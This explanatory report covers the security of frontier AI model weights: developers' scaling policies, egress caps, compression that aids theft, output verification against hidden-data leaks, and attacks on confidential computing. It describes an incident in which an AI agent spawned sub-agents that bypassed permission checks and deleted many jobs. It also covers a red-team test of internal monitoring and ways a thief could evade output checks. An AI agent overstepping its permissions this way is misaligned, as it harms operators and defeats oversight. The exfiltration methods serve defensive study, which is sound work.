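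In the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers the standard had to stop. The earlier text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign state. A revised footnote, effective 14 May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The revision, which Anthropic called minor, changed few words but excluded some of the people best placed to steal a model. RAND's experts had broadly agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

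Anthropic made the larger change in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two sets of measures differ considerably on weight security.

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
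|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly at SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Ambitious "moonshot" research projects on security, and logging of all critical AI development | Security roughly at SL4 |

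Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry column unilaterally and unconditionally. It has made some further commitments that apply if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. A separate roadmap lists its more detailed security goals, which the policy describes as public targets and not hard commitments. By April 2026 the company reported that it had launched the moonshot projects, and it replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals for the work itself.

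The company justifies the change by arguing that the danger depends on the whole industry. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. This is a reasonable argument about pausing, but it applies less well to guarding weights, because stricter security slows a company down without giving up the lead as a long pause might. When several companies have similar models, a thief can steal from whichever guards them worst, so one company's spending on security may do the world little good. Its security matters more when its model is better than the others. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls Model 2, the unreleased system that Anthropic uses internally, probably the world's best model. If so, a thief could not have got an equally good model from a competitor.

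The recommendation of SL4 also depends on thresholds that Anthropic sets and revises itself. It changed the threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 and the one for automated research in July. It said both changes were meant to track the danger better. thezvi thinks the new research threshold is fine, but worries that the weapons threshold now covers only whether a model can replace scarce experts, which leaves out other ways a model might help.

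OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) ties security to its own two thresholds, High and Critical, rather than to RAND's scale. It allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) uses RAND's scale, recommending roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Google DeepMind has argued that one company's security measures lose much of their value if the rest of the field does not adopt them. None of the three companies has firmly committed to reaching SL4 regardless of what its competitors do.

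### The reviews of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not independently verify the report. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House and has studied security at both developers, told the newspaper that neither was "even fully at Rand SL-3". The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* had already put frontier companies at roughly that level.

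Anthropic disputed how the newspaper characterised the assessments, and said that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to the precise rating, because reviewers who cannot inspect a network may miss undisclosed defences as well as flaws in the ones the company advertises.

The objection barely changes the broader conclusion, because Anthropic said much the same about itself in its August 2026 Risk Report. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reviews the report's appendix on weight security. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections cover criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together new zero-days. The company says no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers. According to Faisal, it also says it is investing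 heavily to develop that ability.

Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders also bears on its disputed rating, because reducing the risk from insiders is a central aim of SL3. RAND and Anthropic may define a "sophisticated" insider differently, and a company can protect against more than its standard covers. Still, a standard that leaves out the most capable insiders would seem to fall somewhat short of full SL3, which is about where the reported reviews placed the company. OpenAI's rating has less public evidence behind it.

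The August report describes Anthropic's defences as of 15 July, and they may have improved since. But the report also gives reasons to expect that protecting the weights will get harder. Anthropic keeps adding computing capacity at different providers, some with less mature security than others, and each new site gives attackers another place to try. AI is improving attackers' skills faster than companies can strengthen their defences. Anthropic also expects theft to become more attractive as it checks customers more carefully and makes its models harder to copy through their answers, because stealing the weights becomes a comparatively better way to get an unrestricted model.

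Rosen says a higher level would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). These steps could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser whom RAND also consulted for its study, told the *Financial Times* that the companies could do a lot more and that governments should require it.

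### Checking a rating from outside

An outsider cannot observe a company's security level directly, because RAND defines each level by the attacks that a system would stop. A company that has never noticed a theft may have excellent defences, poor detection or no determined enemies. An outsider could in principle check whether the company has the measures in the benchmark, but companies reasonably keep the details secret because a list of gaps would help a thief.

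Anthropic's August report, for example, lists ten controls over the weights, including limits on how much data can leave, two-person approval for access, a ban on unapproved programs, hardware security keys and hourly logins for people with powerful cloud accounts. Six of these have caveats, but the company removed the caveats from the public version and did not say which six controls they apply to. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the limit on outgoing data applies at every site, which might determine whether a thief could get a two-terabyte file out.

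Companies can also be mistaken about their own controls. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic failed to notice that traffic from its human feedback vendors was running without the biology classifiers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the record of what they would have flagged. In another case, an employee whose AI use was unmonitored set an AI agent to work on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how Anthropic found out. Neither incident exposed any weights, but a questionnaire would not have revealed either problem, even if the company had answered honestly.

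Outsiders can assess a company's security better when the company gives them access. A researcher from METR spent three weeks in February and March 2026 trying to defeat Anthropic's system for monitoring how its models are used inside the company, and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The exercise did not test the protection of model weights. RAND's benchmark already requires roughly this kind of test for the weights' defences at SL3.

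*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes making such access routine. Independent auditors would get deep, secure access to confidential information, use it to check a company's safety and security claims, and assess the company's practices against relevant standards. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. They range from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. An auditor with this access could read the six caveats, check which sites they affect, and publish a conclusion without disclosing the gaps.

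Anthropic's current policy contains a milder version of this. Once a model can automate AI research, the company plans to have at least one expert and disinterested outside party review its risk reports. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a formal role in governing Anthropic, has been able to request an outside review before then. thezvi notes that the trust did not request one for the August report, and thinks it should next time. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, although the trust can approve the choice, and different reviewers may see different parts of the unredacted text. The company also reduced its internal check in July. It now requires sharing the complete report with at least 200 employees, instead of with all staff who have regular clearance.

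Auditors would still need a definite standard to audit against. RAND's benchmarks are mostly short descriptions, so two competent auditors could reasonably disagree about whether an interface to the weights is restricted enough for SL3. The SL5 Standard may be easier to use because it builds on a catalogue that security assessors already know, but it covers only the highest level, which no company has reached. Auditors with deep access would also learn where the defences are weak, so a foreign intelligence agency might find it worthwhile to recruit one.

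## Limiting how much data can leave

Anthropic's list of controls over its weights includes a limit on outgoing data, which works even when nobody has noticed the intruder. The limit helps defenders because weights are far larger than the text a model sends out. At two bytes per token, a 500-token answer takes up about one kilobyte, while the model in the earlier example takes up two terabytes, or two billion times as much. If a building's outgoing lines can carry only a fixed amount of data each day, even a skilled thief on the network can take no more than that amount.

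### How long a copy takes

The arithmetic is simple:

time to copy = file size in bits ÷ (compression factor × outgoing rate)

The compression factor is how many times smaller the thief can make the file before sending it. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, so an uncompressed copy takes 16,000 seconds to send at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second and 16 million seconds at one megabit (a million bits) per second.

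| Outgoing rate | Uncompressed | Compressed tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 18.5 days |

A thief could copy a model's weights overnight at a gigabit per second, but would need half a year at a megabit per second. That gives the company time to notice, and the model loses some of its value in the meantime. But the thief can eliminate most of this delay by compressing the weights first.

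The outgoing rate here means the total across all routes out. A thief who controls a thousand servers, each limited to one megabit per second, can send out a gigabit per second. The cap therefore has to apply at a boundary that all the traffic crosses, as well as to individual machines.

### Air gaps, enclaves, caps and couriers

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out a detailed design for such a boundary. It begins with an air gap around the network for developing, training and internally using the most sensitive models. This network can include several data centres and offices, connected by encrypted lines. Traffic on each line passes through at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one company's product does not expose the data.

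An air gap keeps outsiders from logging in, but it doesn't stop an insider or malware that someone has carried across. The standard therefore adds a second boundary inside the first. Machines with direct access to the weights operate in weight enclaves, which are small, isolated parts of the network. Training, inference, fine-tuning and research on a model's internal workings must happen there. Everything else stays outside, including experiments that AI models run.

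An enclave contains as little software as possible and runs only code that the company has tested, approved and signed. The signature is a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The machine will not run a program without a valid signature, so an intruder cannot simply start a program that copies data. An intruder might still leak data by running a sequence of approved operations that are each harmless alone. The standard says current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this. It suggests checking that operations run in an approved order, or combining them into larger blocks that engineers have verified as a whole.

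At the edge of each enclave, hardware caps the rate at which data can leave. This egress limit is meant to hold even if every other defence fails and nobody detects the theft. The limit depends on the model being much larger than the data that has to leave for legitimate reasons, and where it isn't, the standard calls for other controls. A company can make a low cap easier to work under by sending less data. For example, it can remove the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, or have the strongest model send only the plan for an experiment and let weaker models outside the enclave carry it out. Version 0.1 doesn't specify how low the cap should be. Companies would set it based on the model's size and how long they want a theft to take.

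Larger transfers go on encrypted drives. Each enclave has to fit within a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly, so a company that wants to move a model to another site needs someone to carry it. A courier who delivers two terabytes a day averages 185 megabits per second, far more than a tight cap would allow, but people have to prepare, approve and transport each drive, which is harder to do unnoticed. Someone who steals a drive on the way can't read the data without the key.

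These rules would be very awkward for a company that spreads one training run over several sites. Each site usually computes changes to the weights from its own share of the data, and the sites then combine these updates. An update contains a number for every weight, so without compression it is roughly as large as the model. At one megabit per second, a single exchange for the two-terabyte model would take 185 days, and training needs a great many exchanges. A faster link would not solve the problem, because it could also carry the weights out.

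The standard says that such training may prove infeasible or may need a very different method. One idea it labels speculative is for sites to exchange updates once a day by courier during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. It also leaves open whether several encryption devices in series could make long-distance lines safe enough to replace the couriers. A company with one very large site could probably follow the rule as written. The rule would be harder for Anthropic to follow because it keeps adding capacity at different providers.

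### How small a stolen model can be

The table assumes tenfold compression, and a company that sets a cap needs to know how far off that might be. Quantisation for everyday use generally shrinks models to about a quarter of their original size without much loss, but the compressed model still has to run quickly. A thief can accept a file that is unusable until someone has spent time and computing power restoring it. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much further a thief could compress the weights as a result.

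The researchers compressed two small open-weight models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have 1.5 and 7 billion weights stored at 16 bits each. They then restored the models, trained them briefly to repair the damage, and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25 per cent. At 1.15 bits per weight, the smaller model scored 54.9 per cent, against 56.5 for the original. The paper calls this sixteenfold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14.

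The larger model's score fell much more, from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent at 1.5 bits per weight and by five points even at three bits. Some of the difference may come from the repair training, which used a billion tokens for the smaller model and only 50 million for the larger one. Even a billion tokens is about 0.01 per cent of the text in Qwen2's original training. A model with random weights still scored no better than guessing after the same repair training, so the compressed file must have preserved most of the restored models' knowledge.

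The most alarming figure comes from Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, which the researchers compressed 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight. The restored weights were numerically close to the originals. But this figure has the least evidence behind it, because the researchers lacked the resources to evaluate that model fully, so the study doesn't show that the restored version could do anything useful. They did find signs that larger models are easier to compress, which is a reason to take the figure seriously.

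All these compression factors start from 16 bits per weight. The two-terabyte example already uses eight, so a thief could compress it by only half the factor the paper reports. The next table applies the study's compression levels to that model of two trillion weights, which is a long extrapolation given how small the tested models were.

| Bits per weight | File size | Time at 1 megabit per second | Result in the study |
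|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 terabytes | 185 days | Starting point of the example, not a test |
| 3.01 | 753 gigabytes | 70 days | Qwen2-7B lost 5.0 points |
| 1.5 | 375 gigabytes | 35 days | Qwen2-7B lost 22.0 points |
| 1.15 | 288 gigabytes | 27 days | Qwen2-1.5B lost 1.6 points |
| 0.58 | 145 gigabytes | 13 days | Qwen2-1.5B lost 8.1 points |
| 0.1 | 25 gigabytes | 2.3 days | Llama-3-70B's weights stayed close to the originals; no full evaluation |

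A company should therefore base its cap on the smallest copy that would still be worth stealing, not on the size of the full file. To make stealing the full two-terabyte file take at least a year, a cap of about 500 kilobits per second is enough. If a thief would settle for the 0.58-bit version, the cap has to be about 37 kilobits per second. The study didn't test a frontier model, so a careful company would set the cap lower still, although this would leave less capacity for its own staff.

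Brown and colleagues also tried defences that alter the weights themselves. Training a model so that its weights were harder to compress raised the thief's cost by only 3 to 10 per cent. They considered rearranging the weights on the server at regular intervals, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces copied at different times do not fit together. A thief can get around much of this by converting each piece to a standard form, although recovering a whole model at once proved much harder than recovering one layer.

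The researchers were more hopeful about a hidden watermark that records when and where a particular copy was used. Marking a layer takes a tenth of a second, and the mark survived further training. They didn't test whether someone could deliberately remove it, and heavy compression might also damage it. A watermark can only help the company trace a copy after it has been stolen.

### Why a cap alone fails for a public service

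A company that uses a model only internally might manage with 37 kilobits per second. At two bytes per token, that is about 200 million tokens a day, which is plenty for human readers but perhaps too little for a company running thousands of AI agents.

A large public service needs to send out far more data. Suppose it sends out a trillion tokens a day. At two bytes each, they amount to two terabytes, the size of the entire model. A cap that allows this traffic would also allow a complete copy of the weights to leave every day. The SL5 standard avoids this problem by excluding the public from the network. It is mainly intended for a company close to automating AI research, for which internal use may be worth more than sales to customers.

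A thief probably couldn't replace every answer with stolen data, because customers would notice. Brown and colleagues estimated how long it would take to steal a model with 1.8 trillion weights more discreetly. They assumed 200,000 fake accounts, each receiving ten pages of text a day, with a tenth of the bits carrying hidden data. Stealing the uncompressed model would take 6,000 days, and stealing a copy compressed 32-fold would take 188. If the company has a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing the theft each day, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing from about 0.25 per cent to 83 per cent.

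The detection rate is a guess, and the theft's chance of success depends heavily on it. If the chance of detection were 1 per cent a day, even the compressed theft would succeed only about 15 per cent of the time. The kind of output matters even more. If the average user also receives one image and half an hour of speech a day, stealing the compressed copy takes less than five hours. The paper suggests keeping the language model on separate servers from those that send out the finished images and speech, so that the machines holding its weights need to send out only its own, much smaller, output.

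The company can also compress the text. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to predict the text, so that predictable words need fewer bits. With versions of that model trained for particular topics, they shrank chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their size. When they asked the model to shorten its answers to competition mathematics problems before compression, the answers shrank to less than 4 per cent of their original size. With text compressed to a tenth, the trillion-token service needs 200 gigabytes a day, and a thief would need ten days instead of one to send out an uncompressed copy of the weights. But if the thief can also compress the weights tenfold, the theft would again take one day.

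The same paper proposes a much stricter arrangement, in which the most capable model can send out only yes-or-no answers. A weaker model outside its servers drafts each reply, sends the stronger model ten questions, and uses the answers to revise the draft. With 500-token replies, a service producing a trillion tokens a day would need to send only 2.5 gigabytes a day from the stronger model's servers. At that rate, sending out an uncompressed copy of the weights would take 800 days.

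Customers would get worse answers under this arrangement than from the strongest model directly. The researchers tested Haiku, a small Anthropic model, on problems that it had failed and the larger Opus had solved. After Opus answered ten of its questions, Haiku solved 23 to 72 per cent of the problems on the easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 per cent on the harder ones. Opus could see the correct solution while answering, which would not be possible with a real customer's problem. On most of the tests, Haiku did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so customers who paid for the strongest model would mostly be getting a weaker one that had spent longer on the problem. The arrangement makes more sense for a model that a company would otherwise not offer to the public.

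### Checking that the outputs are honest

A public service that can't tightly cap its outgoing data can at least check that its answers are the ones its model would have produced. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this. (Exfiltration means moving data out of a protected system without permission.) In the paper's scenario, the thief has taken over the server that runs the model and can alter every reply. An accomplice poses as a customer and collects the replies, which read normally but carry hidden data in their choice of words, a technique called steganography.

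The check works because a model's randomness is repeatable. To pick a token from the model's probabilities, the software uses a series of random-looking numbers that is fully determined by a starting number, the seed. Suppose the model gives "mat" a 60 per cent probability and "rug" 40 per cent after "the cat sat on the", and the software picks "mat" whenever the next number in the series is below 0.6. If that number is 0.35, an uncompromised server writes "mat". A thief might make it write "rug" instead to send one bit of stolen data. No reader would find that odd, but a separate verification server with the prompt, the reply and the seed can repeat the calculation and find that the word should have been "mat".

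Checking a reply takes less computing than writing it, because the verifier already has the whole text and can process every position at once. The verifier also needs to check only a random sample of replies. If 1 per cent of replies contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one.

An honest server's output sometimes differs from the verifier's too. Chips round their results, and the order in which they add numbers can depend on how busy the server is, so the probabilities shift slightly from run to run. If the number in the example had been 0.5999, a tiny shift could have turned "mat" into "rug". The researchers sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, and the replies split into two continuations at about 5 per cent of the points they reached.

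The verifier therefore estimates how likely each token is, given the seed and the usual rounding noise, and flags the unlikely ones. A thief who wants to avoid flags can choose only among the tokens that would pass. If only one token would pass, it can't carry any stolen data. If two would pass, the thief's choice between them can carry at most one bit, compared with about 16 bits per token without any check.

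Rinberg and colleagues calculated the most data a thief could still send despite the checks, using 500 prompts for each of several open-weight models. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, this was less than 0.5 per cent of the amount possible without checks, so theft would take more than 200 times as long. In the trillion-token example, a copy would take at least 200 days instead of one, or 20 days if the thief compressed the weights tenfold. These figures are worst cases for the company, not measurements of an actual theft.

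The paper reports its false-alarm rate inconsistently, as below 10⁻² (1 per cent) in the abstract but 10⁻² per cent, a hundred times lower, in the introduction. A service that sends a trillion tokens a day and checks all of them would get up to ten billion false flags a day at the first rate and 100 million at the second, both far too many for people to review one by one.

The method also covers only data hidden in the text. The researchers assume that the thief has no side channels, such as the timing of replies, the behaviour of memory caches, or power use. They also exclude physical theft and someone uploading the weights from a developer's laptop. They assume that the thief cannot tamper with the verifier or the logs, or predict which replies the verifier will check. They also assume that no attacker chooses the seed, although another passage of the paper allows outside attackers to choose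 it. The verification server needs its own copy of the weights, which gives thieves one more target, but it sends out very little data, so its egress limit could be very tight.

### From flags to alarms

Rinberg and colleagues let companies decide how many flags should set off an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested the simplest rule, an alarm at the first token in the most serious category. In simulated streams of 250 replies from four models, the rule raised an alarm in at least 98 per cent of the honest streams and in none of the streams from a thief who didn't know the seed. A token fell into that category only if it was both unlikely under the seed and well down the model's own ranking. The thief's substitutions never met the second condition because the thief used only words that the model ranked highly,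 but rounding noise occasionally made an honest but unusual word meet both.

Their own test collects evidence over many replies. It measures how often honest replies contain mismatches of different sizes, then looks for a lasting excess of mismatches over those rates. Its alarm threshold keeps the chance of a false alarm below 1 per cent, however long the test runs. It detected every stream from the thief without the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 replies depending on the model, and raised no false alarms.

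That guarantee holds only while the prompts, model, hardware and software stay similar to those in the calibration period, so a company would have to recalibrate after significant changes. It would also have to be sure that nobody had compromised the server before calibration, because otherwise the test would treat the thief's behaviour as normal.

A thief who knows the seed is harder to catch, because they can limit their changes to places where two candidate words are almost tied and honest servers vary too. The test caught every such stream from Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token but none from Qwen3-30B-A3B at 0.030, because that model's honest replies vary more. Testing more than 250 replies might catch more of these streams. The accomplice in these tests needed the probabilities of the leading candidate words, which Anthropic's interface doesn't provide, though Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues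 think a slower method could work without them.

If a thief could sustain 0.030 bits per token across the service's trillion daily tokens, about 3.8 gigabytes would leak each day. Stealing the two-terabyte model would take 526 days, or 53 with tenfold compression, so checking the outputs is worthwhile for a file that size. But leaking the 32-byte key to an encrypted backup or a courier's drive would take only about 8,400 tokens, or 17 replies of 500 tokens each, and no practical cap on a public service can prevent a leak that small.

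## Protecting weights in use: chips, buildings and suppliers

Encrypting the stored weights protects them only while the key stays secret and the model is not in use. No chip can yet run a large model on encrypted numbers at a useful speed, so the weights must be readable in the memory of the machine running it. An administrator, a technician with a probe, or a hacker who controls the operating system could try to copy them from there.

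Confidential computing is the main attempt to protect weights while they are in use. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an addition to the usual encryption of stored data and network traffic. Sensitive work runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the hardware whose memory is hidden from the rest of the machine, even from the software that manages the machine. More than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society, consulted for the paper, ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the priorities for AI security.

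### From encrypted file to encrypted answer

Suppose a developer wants to run the two-terabyte model from the earlier example in a cloud company's data centre. It stores the encrypted file there and keeps the key on its own server. So far the developer has to trust only the encryption and the people who can get into its key server. The cloud company's staff could copy the file but couldn't read it.

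To run the model, the developer rents a machine with a main processor (the host) and several accelerators, the chips that do the AI computing. The developer starts a confidential virtual machine on the host. This is a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the cloud company's software never holds. Intel sells this feature as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP. The developer no longer has to trust the cloud company's operating system, but must still trust the processor's maker and the firmware that sets up the protection.

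Before sending the key, the developer needs evidence that the machine is protected, which attestation provides. The hardware takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software that the virtual machine loads at launch, and signs it with a key that only this processor should have. A certificate from the maker confirms that this signing key belongs to a genuine chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works with an Intel host and NVIDIA's accelerators. The GPU also issues a signed report, and it releases the keys for its encrypted session only after the whole chain of signatures has been verified. The developer therefore relies on both makers to protect their signing secrets, because a thief who obtained one could make a fake machine pass attestation.

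If the reports match what the developer expects, its key server sends the decryption key to the virtual machine. The check depends on the list of approved software, so the developer also has to trust whoever writes that software and maintains the list. The virtual machine decrypts the file and sends the weights over an encrypted link to the accelerators, which decrypt them on arrival. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system, lists the virtual machine as a critical trusted component because it has full control over the GPU's configuration.

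Data is encrypted on the links between accelerators, but the weights are readable inside each accelerator. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that NVIDIA's confidential mode controls who may read the GPU's memory but does not encrypt its contents, because decrypting the weights on every pass would slow computation too much. During computation, the developer must therefore rely on the chip's access controls and trust everyone who can physically reach the chip.

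The answer goes back over the encrypted link to the virtual machine, which encrypts it for the customer. This process doesn't check what the answer contains, so the developer still needs egress limits and output checks.

Confidential computing has advanced since RAND's experts judged it not ready for production. Gekker and colleagues describe joint work by Microsoft and OpenAI, and by Amazon and Anthropic, to bring it to services that customers use. But Jain and colleagues say most inference still runs without it, and put the delay it adds at roughly 10 to 20 per cent.

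### What present accelerators lack

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for accelerators that can protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host. Each chip would have a built-in identity, key storage that the host cannot reach, and control over access to its memory. Weights would arrive encrypted from their origin and be decrypted only inside the accelerator. The chip would have to block the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting anything, and finish encrypting its results before restoring that access.

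NVIDIA's Blackwell chips fall short of this because their memory isolation and code checks depend on a TEE in the host processor. The weights are therefore no more secure than the host, and researchers keep finding ways into hosts. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP. The attack interferes with how the processor routes data internally, so that some memory protections never switch on even though the start-up checks pass. A malicious operator can then read a customer's confidential virtual machine or forge its attestation. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports another software-only attack, on an older generation of AMD server processors, that recovered the root secret behind the keys that sign attestation reports.

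Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that companies can't buy, removes the need to trust the host processor. The accelerator isolates its own memory, and its firmware enforces an approved order of operations, which is one of the remedies the standard suggests for leaks through combined operations.

The protection covers the links inside a machine and between neighbouring GPUs, but Jain and colleagues note that it does not extend to the ordinary network between racks. They also note that one machine without the feature breaks the guarantee for the whole group. A single rack may be enough to serve a model but not to train one, and Gekker and colleagues found that most work on confidential computing has focused on inference.

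The standard also criticizes chipmakers for leaving physical attacks out of their threat models, the lists of attacks a product is meant to withstand. Until recently this omission seemed fairly minor, because physical attacks appeared to need an expensive laboratory.

### Physical attacks for under $1,000

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built an interposer, a small device that sits between a server's memory module and its slot and records the traffic. They did it for less than $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

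The traffic was encrypted, but on current server processors the same data at the same memory address always looks the same after encryption, so an observer who can't decrypt it can still recognise repeats. The researchers used these patterns to recover the attestation key of an Intel machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. They could then sign reports for machines with no protection. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them pass the check while running GPU work unprotected. A developer's key server that relied on those reports would presumably have sent the attackers the key to the weights.

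*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a cheaper device that interferes with memory instead of eavesdropping on it. Its parts cost $159, not counting research and assembly. The device drops selected writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. Encryption doesn't prevent this because it keeps data secret without showing whether the data is current. The attack disrupted protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD systems, and on Intel's TDX it let a virtual machine with a backdoor pass attestation as a trusted one.

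The device takes minutes to install, and the rest of the attack happens in software. The researchers name three ways an attacker might get the physical access to install it: a dishonest technician or contractor, tampering while the server is in transit, and a legal order. The legal order should concern any developer that rents computing capacity abroad, because the local government could use one to get access without breaking in.

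Intel and AMD both said that attacks like TEE.fail fall outside their threat models. *TEE.fail* (Intel, 2025) states that the research does not change Intel's position, and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (AMD, 2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations. AMD does sometimes go further than its threat model requires, as in December 2025, when it released fixes for a different attack that needed physical access (AMD, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*). But firmware can't fix the weakness behind TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them no update could change the memory encryption in processors it had already made.

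The makers' position is reasonable for a company that runs its own guarded data centre. It is much less satisfactory for a company that buys confidential computing to avoid trusting the cloud provider's staff, because those staff have physical access to the machines.

Intel's earlier version for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, which defeats this kind of pattern-matching. But it protected only 512 megabytes of memory, whereas the server version is meant to protect a terabyte. Intel dropped the earlier version partly because it was slow. Sakurai (2026) concludes in *TEE Anchor* that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not currently realistic, and that developers should verify a machine's location instead.

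### Proving where a machine is

Ordinary attestation proves what kind of chip is running and what software it loaded, but not whether the chip is in a guarded building or on an attacker's workbench. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden showing that an attacker can divert a connection that relies on attestation. The client then checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

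Sakurai's remedy uses the unique identity number in each processor. The organisation that runs a data centre signs a certificate for every processor it owns. Before releasing a key, a developer checks both the chipmaker's evidence that the processor is genuine and the organisation's certificate that it owns that processor. The extra check took about five milliseconds on an Intel TDX machine. Intel ships a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD has one for cloud providers.

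This would stop an attacker who buys a server and attacks it at home, but not one inside the data centre, a case that Sakurai explicitly leaves to the organisation. The certificate is also tied to the chip rather than its location, so if someone carries a server out of the building, the certificate stays valid until the owner notices and revokes it. A developer that adopts such a scheme therefore still relies on the data centre's physical security and staff.

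### Two alternatives

Jain and colleagues developed CloakLM, a software method designed to make stolen memory contents hard to use. Gekker and colleagues favour a new kind of device, the secure weight module, which would seal the whole computation inside tamper-resistant hardware.

| | Confidential computing | CloakLM | Secure weight module |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator must trust | The chipmakers, the approved software and everyone who can touch the machine | The host's operating system, hypervisor and drivers | The device's maker and whoever manages its keys |
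| Weights in the accelerator's memory | Readable, behind access controls | Readable, but scattered | Inside a sealed enclosure |
| Effect on speed | About 10 to 20 per cent more delay | None measurable per token; slower start-up | Target of less than 10 per cent loss |
| Status | On sale | Research software | Not yet built |

To run quickly, common AI programs store a model's weights in long, unbroken stretches of GPU memory, in a predictable order. A thief with a raw copy of that memory can therefore work out where one layer ends and the next begins, even without the software's record of what is stored where. To counter this, CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters their contents across memory in two-megabyte blocks. It also fills the link between host and GPU with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data over it.

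The researchers tested the defence on three open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion weights. For the 8-billion-weight model, the share of memory in unbroken stretches fell from 91 to 2 per cent. In about eight hours, the researchers could reassemble up to 11 gigabytes of a model from a memory dump without the defence, but not even 64 megabytes with it. The extra traffic increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

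Normal operation did not slow measurably as long as the software reshuffled memory no more than about once every 1,000 to 1,500 steps. Loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte. If that held for the two-terabyte model, with ten chips each loading 200 gigabytes at the same time, each start would take nearly four minutes longer, which a company would hardly notice.

These results are limited evidence of how the defence would hold up against a capable thief. Jain and colleagues say they want reconstruction to cost more than training the model again, but they tested only an eight-hour attempt with an existing method, which tries different orders of the blocks until the model works. A state agency with a complete memory dump could spend months on it and might match the blocks by statistical patterns in the numbers. The researchers also ran the tests on only one or two mid-range GPUs and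 only simulated eavesdropping on the link.

CloakLM also relies entirely on the host being secure, a dependence that confidential computing is designed to avoid. An attacker who controls the operating system can look up where each block went. The two methods cover different weaknesses, and a company could use them together. CloakLM requires few enough resources that adding it makes sense, but it is not a strong layer of protection.

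In 2024, RAND recommended a sealed device for running models, and Gekker and colleagues describe in more detail what such a device would require. Their module would store the weights and do all the computing behind a minimal interface. It would have no operating system, no hypervisor and no general-purpose instructions that an intruder could use to copy the weights. The weights would sit in write-once memory, and only fixed pathways would connect that memory to the area for inputs and outputs. An independent monitor would watch for invalid operations. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its secrets.

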